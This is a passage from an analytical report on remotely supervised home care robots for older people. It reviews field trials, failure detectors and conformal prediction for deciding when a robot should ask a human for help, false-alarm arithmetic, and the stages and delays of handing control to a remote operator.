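Luperto and colleagues say that monitoring let them handle most problems remotely and reduced the number of home visits. They do not publish a count of either, so the size of the reduction is unknown. The best evidence comes from the trial's second round, most of which took place during the Covid-19 lockdown, when technicians could not visit. All the residents then living with a robot agreed to continue, and the team supported them from a distance until the end.

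Remote support still had limits, because a centre can explain to a resident why her robot has stopped working, but someone has to bring her a new one. Replacing the motor control board or battery in three robots took about two weeks each time. The team had also prepared motion-sensor lights to help robots dock in the dark, but did not install them because of the pandemic.

The paper also claims that supervision made residents more accepting of the robot when something went wrong. The best example is the man in Milan, who said after the bad night that he felt neither confident nor safe. Later he suspected that the robot was moving around while he was out. In fact he had come home briefly, which set off a task, then gone out again for a couple of minutes and seen the robot moving when he returned. Both times a technician could work out what had happened and tell him. He stayed in the trial,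 and at the end he gave the robot five out of five for feeling safe while it moved.

A good explanation quite plausibly keeps people willing to use the robot. But every resident had the same supervision, so there is no group without it to compare them with. The questionnaire's 16 statements covered the robot but not the technicians or the monitoring. People in a trial for months may also come to trust the robot simply because they get used to it. The cases support the claim for a few people on particular occasions, but they don't show how much acceptance rose or whether supervision was the cause.

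The questionnaire is more informative about which failures bother people. Residents gave a median score of five out of five for feeling safe and comfortable while the robot drove, although it had the most trouble with driving. Once the robot had reached the resident, conversations worked 98% of the time, but residents rated the ease of interacting with it by voice at only 2.5. Slow replies, caused partly by poor internet connections, seem to have been the main irritation. These delays would not appear in a log that records only whether the robot eventually got an answer.

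Residents' scores did not always predict whether they wanted to keep the robot. One resident in Milan gave two out of five both for feeling comfortable around the moving robot and for interacting with it. But the resident asked to keep it after the trial and did so for another two months, saying it had been a great support.

### Twenty homes in Erfurt

A German project, SYMPARTNER, tested a companion robot in 20 single-person households in Erfurt in the first half of 2018. The robot reminded people of appointments, suggested walks and said good night. It had no speech recognition, so residents answered on a touch screen. Each resident had the robot for about a week, including five full days with no technician present.

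In *Living with a Mobile Companion Robot in your Own Apartment*, Gross, Scheidig and colleagues report that the robots were in working order for about 90% of their time in the homes. They were out of action for 311 hours, but 92 of those hours were in one household, where the robot worked for only 39% of its stay.

Most breakdowns came from hardware trouble and failed docking, such as when a robot rolled away from its charger on an uneven floor. Technicians could log in to restart a crashed program, but when the robot was lost and could not reach its charger, the resident had to push it there and turn a key to restart it. Gross and colleagues wanted a system that needed less remote support before attempting trials of up to three months, which suggests that the technicians had been fairly busy, but Gross and colleagues don't report how many remote repairs there were.

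The robots in Erfurt found the resident in 620 of 798 searches, or 78%, close to the 76% in MoveCare. The figures are not strictly comparable, because a search in Erfurt counted as successful only if the resident touched the robot to confirm she was there. But both teams, using different robots, had trouble with this apparently simple job. High-backed armchairs hid people from the camera, and the sensors sometimes failed to detect that someone had gone out.

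Most people in Erfurt enjoyed being asked for help. They talked to the robot about its stupidity and wondered what it would do next. Gross and colleagues counted the rescues as mental stimulation, but warn that most of these people were patient, fairly comfortable with technology and keen for the project to succeed. Helping a confused robot may be enjoyable for a week, but it seems unlikely to remain so after a year, or to appeal to someone in pain who needs the robot to work.

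Both projects depended on residents who could get up, understand the robot's requests for help and push it. MoveCare excluded people with cognitive impairment, and only four of the 20 people in Erfurt had any. If a resident can't help the robot, the oversight centre or someone nearby has to deal with the requests that residents handled themselves in these trials.

### More recent trials

*A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots* (2025) describes a trial in Italy, Switzerland and the Netherlands from September to December 2022. About a third of the 90 participants were older adults, and the rest were their relatives and professional carers. The main robot, Misty, stood on a table, gave reminders and responded to touch. The researchers disabled its ability to move around so that nobody would trip over it.

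Keeping the robot stationary avoided the problems with doors, docking and searching seen in MoveCare, but others remained. Most participants had no stable WiFi, so the researchers installed mobile hotspots. They phoned each older person after two days to check for faults, but malfunctions still frustrated some users. Many were also disappointed that they could not talk to the robot, which was a limit of the design rather than a malfunction. The study gives no count of malfunctions, and its findings come mainly from interviews.

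*The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a trial in New Hampshire with Brian Marquis, who is 59 and has dementia and a brain injury, and his wife Brenda, who uses a motorized wheelchair. Their mobile robot, Stretch, prompts Brian to eat, drink, exercise and take his medicine, and reminds him to wash when sensors detect that he has gone into the bathroom. Brenda used to have groceries delivered because she was afraid to leave him alone for long, but now she leaves him with the robot while she goes shopping.

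Her account is good evidence that the robot has made their lives easier. It also shows that a failure could matter much more here than in MoveCare. If the robot stops in the hallway while she is out, there may be nobody to push it back, and her husband may not notice a missing reminder. O'Brien does not say what happens then, or how often the robot has needed human help.

*UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025), the University of New Hampshire's own account, describes a pilot with five families, lasting about six months each. Momotaz Begum, who leads the robot's technical development, says that it can operate autonomously in real homes but is still "a research prototype maintained by graduate students". New technical problems arise with new participants, and the team has not yet built up technical and customer support.

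One participant asked for a daily reminder to wear suitable shoes on his walks, then found it intrusive because he already knew what to put on. As with the pyjamas in Milan, the robot was working as intended, but this time the resident had chosen the function himself. A resident who agrees to a function at the start of a service may no longer want it a few months later.

Neither account of the New Hampshire trial gives a failure rate, so the firmest figures still come from MoveCare and SYMPARTNER, whose robots were in homes between 2018 and 2020. Both teams measured their own systems, and they counted failed tasks, times the robot lost its position or hours out of action, but not how often a technician had to intervene. Robots have better software now, but the old problems may remain. *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons,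 2025) describes a test of a therapy robot with five people with dementia and three professionals, in which the robot's speech recognition often failed to understand the people with dementia.

The length of a trial matters as well as the technology. In *Co-STAR* (2026), nine people with dementia used an autonomous robot at home every day for a week. A week is long enough to find out whether they will use the robot at all, but it is unlikely to reveal a coincidence like the one in Milan, which did not show up in several rounds of testing.

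*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026), a review of recent deployments, recommends that operators record docking success, false speech activations and alert rates. These records would make it much easier to compare services. They would have included the false call at midnight, but probably not the trouble with the question about the bus.

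## When should a robot ask for help?

During the night-time incident in Milan, the robot asked for help because it was stuck, not because the call for help had been false. A robot can ask for help only with problems that its software detects. The software must then determine whether a problem justifies interrupting someone, which depends on how much harm a failure would do. Recent research deals mostly with detection.

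### How software detects trouble

The simplest detectors are fixed rules. Giraff-X, the MoveCare robot, asked for help after three failed attempts to dock. If it got no usable answer to a question within 30 seconds, it repeated the question once, then gave up and recorded a failure if there was still no answer. Engineers can test rules like these in advance, and technicians can explain them to residents afterwards. But a timeout shows only that something is taking too long. It can't distinguish a resident who is looking for her hearing aid, and may need more than 30 seconds, from one who is choking and needs help much sooner.

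Software can also compare the expected result of an action with the actual one. If a robot tries to grip a milk carton and its fingers close further than the carton's width, the carton is not between them. Luperto, Monroy and colleagues explain in *Seeking At-Home Long-Term Autonomy of Assistive Mobile Robots* that MoveCare's robot asked for a second weighing when the scale gave an unexpected body weight, since a visitor might have stepped on it. This kind of check misses mistakes that produce normal readings, such as picking up the wrong box of pills when it has the same size and weight as the right one.

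Such checks are harder to write for newer robots, because nobody specifies what each step should achieve. Many of these robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera pictures and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and produces the robot's movements directly. One way to monitor such a model is to compare its successive plans. In the tests in *FailureSpot* (Ma et al., 2026), a model called π0 planned 50 movements at a time, carried out the first five, and then planned again. The old and new plans overlap, and a sharp disagreement between them suggests something is wrong. This method doesn't work for models that plan only one movement at a time.

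Other detectors look for novelty. They learn what successful attempts look like and raise an alarm when the camera pictures or movements differ too much. *VLA-Scope* (2026) lists several detectors of both kinds, including one that compares plans and also has a second AI model judge from the camera pictures whether the task is progressing. Novelty is a poor guide for a robot that must work in many different homes. Gu and colleagues (2025) argue in *SAFE* that a general-purpose robot will often meet unfamiliar tasks and will not necessarily fail at them.

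The most obvious approach, asking for help when the model's confidence in its own output falls, would work little better than asking at random. Gu and colleagues scored failure detectors by how often they rated a failed attempt as more likely to fail than a successful one, so guessing would score 50%. Four detectors based on the model's own output probabilities averaged between 48% and 62% on simulated tasks.

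### From confidence to a decision

A robot's confidence can still be useful if someone first measures how often it is misplaced, which can be done with a statistical method called conformal prediction. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to robots that use a language model to choose their next step. The language models it used are now out of date, but newer failure detectors still rely on conformal prediction.

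In one of their examples, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has two bowls on it, one plastic and one metal. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each letter a probability. Suppose it gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl, 0.30 to the metal one, and little to the rest. The robot needs a cut-off to decide whether 0.30 is high enough that it should ask which bowl the person meant.

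To find the cut-off, the researchers collect example situations, 400 in their experiments, and mark the right option in each. If the model gave the right option a probability of f, the example's score is 1 − f, so a high score means the model assigned low confidence to the right option. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and choose ε, the share of errors they will tolerate. With N examples, the cut-off c is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. For 400 examples and a tolerance of 15%, it is the 341st score.

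In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that has a probability of at least 1 − c. If exactly one option is left, the robot goes ahead with it; otherwise, it asks a person to choose. If c were 0.75, the robot would keep both bowls, because each has a probability of at least 0.25, and so it would ask.

The method relies on ranking. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to fall at any of 401 positions among them. The chance that it falls in the lowest 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%, and in those cases the right option is on the robot's shortlist. An unlucky set of examples could still make the cut-off too lenient, so the researchers calibrate more strictly to be 99% sure of reaching 85%. For 400 examples, their formula gives a tolerance of about 11%.

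This method doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. A worse model leaves more options on the shortlist, so the robot asks for help more often. On a set of kitchen tasks, the robot asked in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2. With GPT-3.5, which the researchers tested without the physical robot, the rate rose to 86%, but 87% of plans were correct with both models.

For tasks with several steps, the researchers calibrate on the step where the model gave the right option its lowest probability. They tested this with a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, with a target success rate of 75%. The arm succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. Few residents would tolerate such frequent requests for long, though a robot in a home might ask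 less, because the researchers had made the test tasks ambiguous on purpose.

The guarantee doesn't cover whether the robot can carry out its plan. In the kitchen tests, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time, above the 85% target, but completed only 76% of the tasks. In about one case in nine, it had the right plan and failed to carry it out. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes that the robot has identified the objects correctly, that it can do what it plans, and that the person gives the right answer.

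The 85% is an average over all situations, so a robot could meet it while being right about nearly every book and wrong about many medicines. The examples also have to resemble the home where the robot works. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect them by asking the person it serves. That is a lot to ask of an 84-year-old before the robot starts work, since labelling 400 examples in their experiments took an hour and a half for single-step tasks and about four hours for longer ones.

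### Detectors for vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model produces movements instead of a list of options, so the robot has no shortlist to show anyone. For these models, successors to the 2023 method apply conformal prediction to a failure score that a separate detector updates throughout the task.

Gu and colleagues built one of these detectors because such models succeed at 80–90% of familiar tasks but only 30–60% of new ones. They noticed that a model's internal activity looked similar in failing attempts across different tasks, so they trained a small network to estimate from this activity whether an attempt was failing. The network adds less than a millisecond to each planning step, whereas having the main model produce ten alternative plans for comparison made planning 1.5 to 2.2 times slower.

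The detector was tested in simulation and on a real robot arm with 13 tasks, using 30 successful and 30 failed attempts at each. On simulated tasks it had not seen in training, the best version rated a failed attempt as more likely to fail than a successful one 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best competing method. This is much better than using the model's own confidence, but it still ranks more than one pair in five wrongly.

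The researchers use conformal prediction to set an alarm limit based on how the score changes during successful attempts. The limit varies over the course of the task. If they set the false-alarm rate at 5%, at most one successful attempt in 20 should cross the limit at any point. The method gives no similar guarantee about how many failures the detector will miss, because it doesn't use failed attempts to set the limit. A care service needs that guarantee more, since an operator can dismiss a false alarm but gets no alert about a missed failure.

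Alarms can also come too late. Gu and colleagues found that their detector could give an early warning, potentially before the failure. But in the real-robot failures they illustrate, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped out of its gripper. An operator can still help a frozen robot, but it is too late to prevent a glass from being dropped.

*FailureSpot* (2026) tries to identify the moment when a failure begins. *VLA-Scope* (2026) predicts whether an attempt will fail, partly from how unusual the first image and the instruction are. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two detectors and raises an alarm if either one does. The paper tests this method in simulation and on six real-world tasks. Combining detectors should catch failures that one alone would miss, but the operator also gets the false alarms from both.

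Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, come closest to what a care service would need. They train their detector only on what happens before a failure, because they suspect that later moments teach it to recognize attempts that have already failed instead of those about to fail. They also choose the alarm threshold to both keep false alarms below a maximum rate and catch a minimum share of failures in time.

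They used 228 simulated tasks and eight real ones. Whenever their method could certify a threshold, both targets held, compared with 57–71% of the time for rival detectors. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40–86% of cases, against 0–21% for the rivals. (Their abstract gives the 86% for both targets, but their list of results gives it only for false alarms.) That is a large improvement but still a weak guarantee for eldercare, because every new resident's home is unfamiliar and the method may miss the target more than half the time in such conditions.

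The detector also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress. Putting this prediction at the top of a help request could be useful. The SRS workstation already opened different tools for different problems, and an operator who knows the robot is about to drop something can stop the robot before working out why.

All these figures come from simulations and from robots doing set tasks. None of them comes from a care robot in someone's home.

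### When is asking worth it?

Even if a robot can estimate the chance of failure perfectly, whether it should ask for help also depends on how much harm the failure would do. A 10% chance of error is tolerable when the error is bringing the wrong book, but not when it is spilling hot soup on someone.

Let p be the chance that the robot fails if it carries on alone, and L the harm if it does. Let h be the cost of asking, including the operator's time and the interruption to the resident, and q the chance that an operator prevents the failure. Carrying on costs pL on average. Asking costs h, plus the harm from failures that the operator doesn't prevent, which is p(1 − q)L. Asking is therefore better when

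h + p(1 − q)L < pL, or more simply, qpL > h.

Suppose each request for help counts as 1 unit of harm and an operator prevents nine failures out of ten. If bringing the wrong book does 5 units of harm, the robot should ask when its chance of failure is above 1/(0.9 × 5), or about 22%. If spilling soup does 50 units, the threshold falls to about 2%. A robot with a 10% chance of failure should therefore fetch the book alone but ask for help with the soup. Ren and colleagues' method cannot reflect this difference within a single calibration, because it counts every error equally. A service could address this by setting a lower error tolerance for dangerous tasks.

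These numbers are invented, and L would be hard to set in practice. Someone at the service would have to decide how many interruptions are acceptable to prevent one scald.

The rule also gives a strange result when operators are busy. If q falls to 0.3 at night, the threshold for soup rises to about 7%, so the robot would carry on at higher risks when help is unlikely. This happens because the rule compares only asking and carrying on, but the robot can also put the soup down and wait. Suppose waiting prevents the spill but the late meal counts as a loss of 3 units to the resident. At a 10% risk, the expected loss is 5 units for carrying on, 4.5 for asking and 3 for waiting, so waiting is best. When a good operator is free, the expected loss from asking is only 1.5, which makes asking the best option.

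A more serious weakness of the rule is that it relies on the robot's own estimate of p, which may be too low. If the real risk of spilling the soup is 10% but the software estimates 1%, the estimate is below the 2% threshold and the robot never asks. In 100 trips it spills the soup about ten times, causing 500 units of harm. If it had asked every time, there would have been 100 requests and about one spill, for a total of 150 units. The robot applies the rule correctly in every case, and the operators cannot correct the mistake because they never receive a request.

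Overconfidence is hardest to rule out for the most dangerous tasks, because the robot should ask for help even when the risk is low. The software has to distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% risk, and a few weeks of trouble-free use won't show whether it can. A robot that spills the soup on 2% of trips has about a 5% chance of getting through 150 trips without an accident. For tasks like this, it seems safer to go back to a fixed rule, such as having an operator approve every trip with hot liquid, than to trust the robot's estimate.

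### Why most emergency alarms would be false

Emergencies are rare, so even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms. As an invented example, suppose a resident has one real emergency a year and her robot checks on her every hour. The detector catches 95% of emergencies and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the checks when nothing is wrong. Even at that low rate, it would give about nine false alarms a year and about one real one.

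If the robot checks once an hour with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, it raises about nine false alarms a year and, on average, 0.95 real ones, so only about one alarm in ten is real. Catching every emergency would hardly change this. Halving the false-alarm rate would help more, but about four alarms out of five would still be false. If the robot checked every minute with the same error rate per check, it would raise more than 500 false alarms a year. A seller who advertises a 0.1% false-alarm rate should have to say how often the detector checks.

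A centre serving 1,000 such homes would get about 24 false alarms a day and two or three real ones. It would also miss about 50 emergencies a year.

The same arithmetic applies to ordinary tasks, and it makes laboratory results hard to carry over to a home. Gu and colleagues collected equal numbers of successful and failed attempts for their real-robot tests. With that mixture, if a detector catches 95% of failures and raises false alarms on 5% of successes, 19 out of 20 alarms are real. If only one task in 100 fails, about one alarm in six is real. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate a limit on how often alarms will be real, which is probably the most useful figure for planning a service, but a centre would have to recalculate it using the failure rate in its own residents' homes.

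Every alarm deserves an answer, even when most are false. In the emergency example, the chance that something is wrong in any given hour is about 0.01%, but it rises to about 10% after an alarm. That is far above the 2% threshold for the soup, and a fall or a stroke could do much more harm than a spill. However, an operator who has answered nine false alarms may be slower to answer the tenth, which would lower q when the emergency is real.

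### Asking the resident first

The robot could easily clear up most false alarms by asking the resident whether she is all right. If this removed nine out of ten false alarms without dismissing any real ones, about half the alarms that reached the centre in the example would be real.

MoveCare handled calls for help this way. According to Luperto and colleagues, the system then phoned a list of carers if the resident said yes, if she did not answer, or if the robot could not get to her. Treating silence as a yes is sensible, because a resident who has lost consciousness cannot answer. Yet there is no call to a carer in the published account of the bad night in Milan, although the robot spent half an hour failing to reach the man. Someone has to decide how long the robot may search before the system phones a carer.

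The team tested the procedure ten times in a flat at a Spanish assisted-living facility, with a person sitting, standing or lying in various places. The robot found the person every time. The time from the call to the end of the conversation averaged 96 seconds and was always under two minutes. However, the bathroom was closed off, and the person answered the robot, so the tests do not show how the system handles silence. A minute and a half may be acceptable after a simple fall, but it is a long time if someone has stopped breathing. If the call for help is clear, a service could ring the carer while the robot is still on its way.

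Residents can also help the robot with its problems, which Luperto and colleagues call "mutual care". Drawing on earlier research, they suggest that people who help their robot will feel that the relationship benefits both sides. The experience of the people in Erfurt who enjoyed rescuing their robot is consistent with this idea. But the MoveCare experiments measured how well the robot found people and collected health data, not whether helping it made anyone fonder of it. Luperto and colleagues also warn that repeated failures could lead residents to reject the whole system.

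In SRS, by contrast, Mast and colleagues had relatives and operators point out objects for the robot after older people objected to doing so.

These findings are compatible because the requests differed. People can easily see why a robot on wheels needs someone to move a chair, whereas recognizing a cup looks like part of its job. The asking rule can also guide the choice of helper. An operator in another town can identify a book with little trouble to the resident, but may be unable to move the chair. If the robot needs to find out which of two cups the resident would like, only the resident can answer. The resident's chance of solving the problem also depends on her health and the time of day.

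The software can also ask for help with the wrong problem. One MoveCare resident recorded only six weights in 12 weeks, and the robot reminded the resident 26 times to use the scale. The resident had been trying to, without success, and eventually told the technicians that the scale might be broken. It was, but they could not replace it during the Covid-19 lockdown. Luperto and colleagues point out that the reminders led to the discovery of the fault. Still, after two or three reminders without a reading, contacting a technician would have made more sense than asking the resident again.

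## What happens while control changes hands?

The handover has six stages, and the resident gets no help until the fifth. The first, detection, lasts from the moment something goes wrong until the robot, a sensor or the resident raises the alarm. The request then waits for a free operator. Connection means opening the camera picture and the voice line and, in SRS, getting the resident's permission. During orientation, the operator works out where the robot is, what it was doing and how the resident is. She then acts, which can mean anything from clicking on a book to ringing for an ambulance. Finally, she returns control to the software.

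The stages can overlap, since an operator can talk to the resident while still looking around the room. But delays in each stage have different remedies. Better sensors, for example, shorten detection but not orientation, which depends on what the operator's screen shows.

### A time budget for a fall

Suppose a woman falls in her hallway at three in the morning and calls out. Published trials have timed only parts of what happens next, so all but one of the durations below are assumptions.

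| Stage | Good night | Bad night |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the robot finds her and asks if she is all right | 1 min 36 s (measured average, MoveCare test flat) | 10 min (assumed) |
| Waiting for a free operator | 30 s (assumed) | 5 min (assumed) |
| Connection | 20 s (assumed) | 2 min (assumed) |
| Orientation | 30 s (assumed) | 2 min (assumed) |
| Action: the operator talks to her and calls a local responder | 1 min (assumed) | 3 min (assumed) |
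| Total until the responder sets out | 3 min 56 s | 22 min |
| Responder's journey | 15 min (assumed) | 40 min (assumed) |
| Total until someone reaches her | about 19 min | 62 min |

In the MoveCare tests, the person always answered the robot, but on the bad night the woman does not, and the robot has trouble finding her. Ten minutes is not an extreme assumption, because the robot in Milan searched for half an hour.

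On the good night, the journey takes almost four-fifths of the total time. A better screen that halved the orientation time would save 15 seconds, which makes little difference to a woman with a broken hip. For someone who is choking, even the total time on the good night is far too long, and only a person already in the building could help.

On the bad night, help would arrive 12 minutes sooner if the centre sent the responder as soon as the robot failed to get an answer, without waiting for an operator to look. But in the earlier invented example, where the robot first asks the resident whether she is all right, about half the alarms that reach the centre are false, so about half the responder's journeys would be unnecessary. A service might accept unnecessary journeys when the resident has not answered, and let an operator look first when she has.

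The table leaves out the return of control, which happens after help arrives. An operator who keeps the woman company until then is busy for another 15 to 40 minutes.

### Why the operator starts out knowing so little

*Real-time Photorealistic Mapping for Situational Awareness in Robot Teleoperation* (2025) uses a standard definition of situation awareness as perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen in the near future. An operator who opens the camera feed may see a bowl of soup on the robot's tray within a second, but it takes her longer to understand that the robot has stopped because of a chair. To predict that the resident is about to get up and move the chair, the operator might need to have seen the previous minute, when she was dealing with a robot in someone else's kitchen.

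Steering by camera adds to the difficulty. An early version of the SRS tablet let relatives steer the robot with controls laid over the video picture. Mast and colleagues found that the robot often hit walls and other obstacles because the camera's field of view was narrow, the network was slow and the relatives could not judge the surroundings accurately. The designers therefore made map-based driving, with automatic obstacle avoidance, the main method. Mast and colleagues give no collision counts for either version, so we can't tell from their report whether the change reduced collisions.

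To test the 3D map on the professional operators' screen, the team had 27 people steer the robot around three rooms containing more than 80 pieces of furniture and household objects. The experiment compared a display without a 3D map, one with a map simplified into flat surfaces and basic shapes, and one with a detailed map made of tiny blocks. Tasks included searching for an object and getting the robot through a narrow gap.

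The results suggested that the 3D maps often helped people judge the surroundings and drive with less uncertainty. Participants did best overall with the detailed map, but the simplified one needs less network capacity and may be good enough when small details don't matter. *A Review of Scene Representations for Robot Manipulators* (2023) describes a similar result from another team, whose users had fewer collisions with a 3D scene in virtual reality than with a flat display.

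A map like this shows the operator what is beside and behind the robot, outside the camera's view. It shows those areas as they were when the robot last observed them, so it is more reliable for furniture, such as a wardrobe, than for the resident, who may have moved.

Map-based driving also relies on the robot's sensors, which can miss obstacles. Mast, Materna and colleagues (2014), in *Semi-Autonomous Domestic Service Robots*, describe a later experiment with Care-O-bot 3, whose automatic collision avoidance used lasers that scanned close to the floor. The researchers put tape along the bottom of some furniture so that the lasers would detect it reliably. For one task, they set up five raised obstacles that the collision avoidance could not detect, and participants had to steer around them using the 3D picture. In a real flat, an operator who trusts the robot to avoid every obstacle could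 drive it into the edge of a table.

A driver who has been reading in an automated car may have to take over when the software reaches its limits. She can grab the wheel at once but needs longer to work out what the traffic is doing. A care robot's operator can similarly have the controls before she understands the situation, but the two cases differ in most other respects. The driver is in the car, can look around by turning her head, and was on the same road a minute earlier. The operator may never have seen the flat before, and there is someone in it who can explain what happened or object to what the operator is doing. The driver of a fast car also has only seconds to respond, whereas many care robots can stop and wait. Measurements of how quickly drivers take over are therefore no basis for estimating how long an operator needs.

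### Steering the robot or letting it drive

If the robot drives itself, the operator should have more attention to spare for the room. *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (Olatunji, Kiselev and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 20 people in a home-like flat at Örebro University in Sweden. The participants played carers, but their average age was 29 and most had a technical background. They sat in a separate room and controlled a telepresence robot through a web browser. A humanoid robot stood in for the resident.

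In assisted driving, participants steered with the mouse while the robot slowed down near obstacles. In autonomous navigation, they clicked a place on the map and the robot found its own way there, though they could switch to assisted driving at any time. Each person tried both methods on a simple task and a complex one. The simple task was to find the resident, exchange greetings and drive back to the charger. The complex task was to inspect the flat, including checking whether the front door was closed, the kitchen tap was running or anything on the floor could cause a fall.

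Olatunji and colleagues conclude that autonomous navigation improved performance on the simple task and that assisted driving was better for the complex one. Participants' ratings of their own performance, on a five-point scale, support this. On the simple task, they gave themselves 4.3 with autonomous navigation and 3.7 with assisted driving. On the complex task, they gave themselves 4.2 with autonomous navigation and 4.5 with assisted driving.

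But overall, people completed everything slightly more often with assisted driving. On the simple task, 19 succeeded with assisted driving and 17 with autonomous navigation. On the complex task, 10 and 11 did. Differences of one or two people mean little, and the comparison is less clear still because the researchers counted some runs in the autonomous condition as assisted driving if the participant had done most of the work that way. The study shows which method people felt they did better with, but not which one worked better.

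The floor result matters more for eldercare. Only nine of the 20 participants noticed the object in the robot's path with autonomous navigation, and only eight with assisted driving, although looking for such hazards was part of the task. Yet after the complex task they rated the amount of information they had gained about the flat above five out of seven. Operators who misjudge how much they have seen have no reason to look again, and some participants skipped the floor check, possibly because they thought they had already seen most of the floor on the way.

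Three people hit something with assisted driving on the simple task, and four did on the complex one. The robot also sometimes hit things when driving itself, because its laser scanned only one horizontal slice of the room, but the researchers did not count those collisions when they assessed performance. The published numbers therefore don't show which method is safer.

Twelve participants switched from autonomous navigation to assisted driving, on average twice per run. Some switched because the robot was stuck or because they wanted to turn it more precisely. Others switched because they worried that it would hit something or could not tell what it was doing. Olatunji and colleagues recommend keeping operators involved at every level of automation, partly so that they don't rely on the robot too much. A service whose operators connect only on request cannot do this before the handover,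 but it could at least show them a short recording of what the robot was doing before it asked for help.

### When to step in

An operator watching a robot has to judge for herself whether it needs help. If she steps in too early, she may interrupt a robot that could have recovered by itself, but waiting too long can leave a resident in trouble. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied this choice with 27 staff and students from CSIRO (Australia's national science agency) and Monash University. They classed 11 as novices, 11 as intermediate and five as experienced.

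Participants watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel systems. They could intervene once in each, by placing a marker on the map to show the robot where to go. The researchers had recorded the robot's movements in advance, so everyone saw the same events until they intervened. Afterwards, the researchers continued the simulation to measure how much more of the tunnels the robot explored.

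Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the others, usually when they saw an obvious sign such as the robot standing still. More experienced people gave it longer to free itself. Experienced participants also placed their markers better, directing the robot away from the trouble spot, while novices and intermediates often pointed it in an unhelpful direction. In one scenario, novices and intermediates sent it into a narrow tunnel that it could not easily get through.

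On average, the robot did not explore significantly more after a novice intervened than it would have alone. Intermediate and experienced participants did better. In one of the four scenarios, however, the robot did better without human help. Its only serious mistake there came near the end, when it chose a tunnel it had already explored, and few people noticed.

Novices were nevertheless as confident as the experienced group, averaging 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10, while intermediates averaged only 4.2. Only 19 people answered that question. Comparisons between the groups are also fragile because only five participants were experienced. Jiang and colleagues seem to have analysed the 108 runs as if they were independent, although each person did four, which would make the differences look more certain than they are.

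The study measured how much tunnel the robot explored, so an unnecessary intervention wasted exploration time and a late one hurt nobody. If a robot is carrying hot soup towards a resident, a needless stop does little harm, but a late one may cause a burn. The study therefore doesn't show that care operators should learn to wait like the experienced group. The finding about placement probably applies better to care robots, because an operator can respond quickly and still send the robot the wrong way.

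Most participants, especially the novices, preferred the robot to ask for help. This suits a service whose operators step in on request, but it doesn't address failures the robot doesn't report.

### When stopping is not safe

While the robot waits for an operator, it has to be in a safe state. A robot carrying a cup can usually just stop, hold the cup level and keep away from the resident. This is harder once she has taken hold of the cup. If the gripper stays closed, she may pull and spill hot tea on herself, but if it opens too soon, the cup may fall. The robot has to detect whether she has a firm grip, because the operator may not be able to tell from the camera image.

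*Handle Anywhere* (Bolli, Bonato and Asada, 2022) describes a robot that serves as a movable handrail. A robot arm on a wheeled base holds a padded bar wherever the resident needs support, such as beside the bed or in front of the toilet. A remote caregiver positions the bar with joysticks, using four camera views and a display of the forces on the bar, and asks the resident over a video link to consent to each movement. In a proof of concept, a physical therapist at a rehabilitation hospital drove the robot and positioned the bar for toileting and bathing.

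Once someone grips the bar, the robot keeps it still. The arm could have been used to pull people up, but Bolli and colleagues decided against this because, in their experience, older adults fear devices that may move unexpectedly. The system alerts the caregiver when the person grabs the bar or lets go, and the arm goes into a protective stop if the force exceeds the load it can carry.

Force measurements on one healthy 23-year-old who weighed 60 kilograms showed that his arms supported at most 20–30% of his weight, or about 12–18 kilograms, in three of four movements, such as standing up in a bathtub. When he sat up in bed, he mainly pulled horizontally. These figures show how much a person may depend on the bar, though a frail 84-year-old could load it differently.

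For this robot, standing still is the right response to a fault only if the bar stays rigid. If the arm went limp or the wheels rolled, the resident would lose her support while leaning on it. A handover could also take that support away, because an incoming operator who did not notice a hand on the bar might try to drive the robot to a better position. The software should therefore refuse drive commands while the grip sensors register a hand. Even if the robot stays still, the resident may be stuck halfway between sitting and standing, and her legs will tire long before a responder arrives.

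Some robots have to move while they bear a person's weight. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DRBA*, describe a walking trainer that follows the patient as she walks, supports her pelvis with an arm that takes some of her weight, and is designed to respond if she falls. They tried it with nine elderly patients who had balance problems. A robot like this cannot freeze whenever the patient leans on it, because she is still moving.

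A robot that lifts a person is the hardest case. To reach a safe state, it would normally lower the person slowly back onto the bed or chair. This works only if the bed or chair is still underneath and the person's arm is not in the way. The robot also has to do it without an operator, since the fault may be in the network. Until someone has shown that such a robot can do this reliably, the sensible rule is to start a lift only when a carer is in the room.

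### Delay and lost connections

Delay makes it harder for an operator to stop a robot in time. Suppose a robot drives at 0.4 metres per second, the picture takes a quarter of a second to reach the operator, she takes a second to react, and her command takes another quarter of a second to get back. The robot travels 60 centimetres before it starts to brake. With no network delay, it would still travel 40 centimetres. A faster connection shortens the distance, but the robot has to rely on its own sensors to stop for a resident who steps in front of it.

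In *A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy*, Contreras, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2024) reviewed 38 papers on mobile robots that have arms and can share or exchange control with a human. They found that researchers know delay and unreliable connections cause trouble, but often ignore or do not measure them. As one remedy, they suggest that the robot switch to its own software when the delay is long and let the operator steer when it is short.

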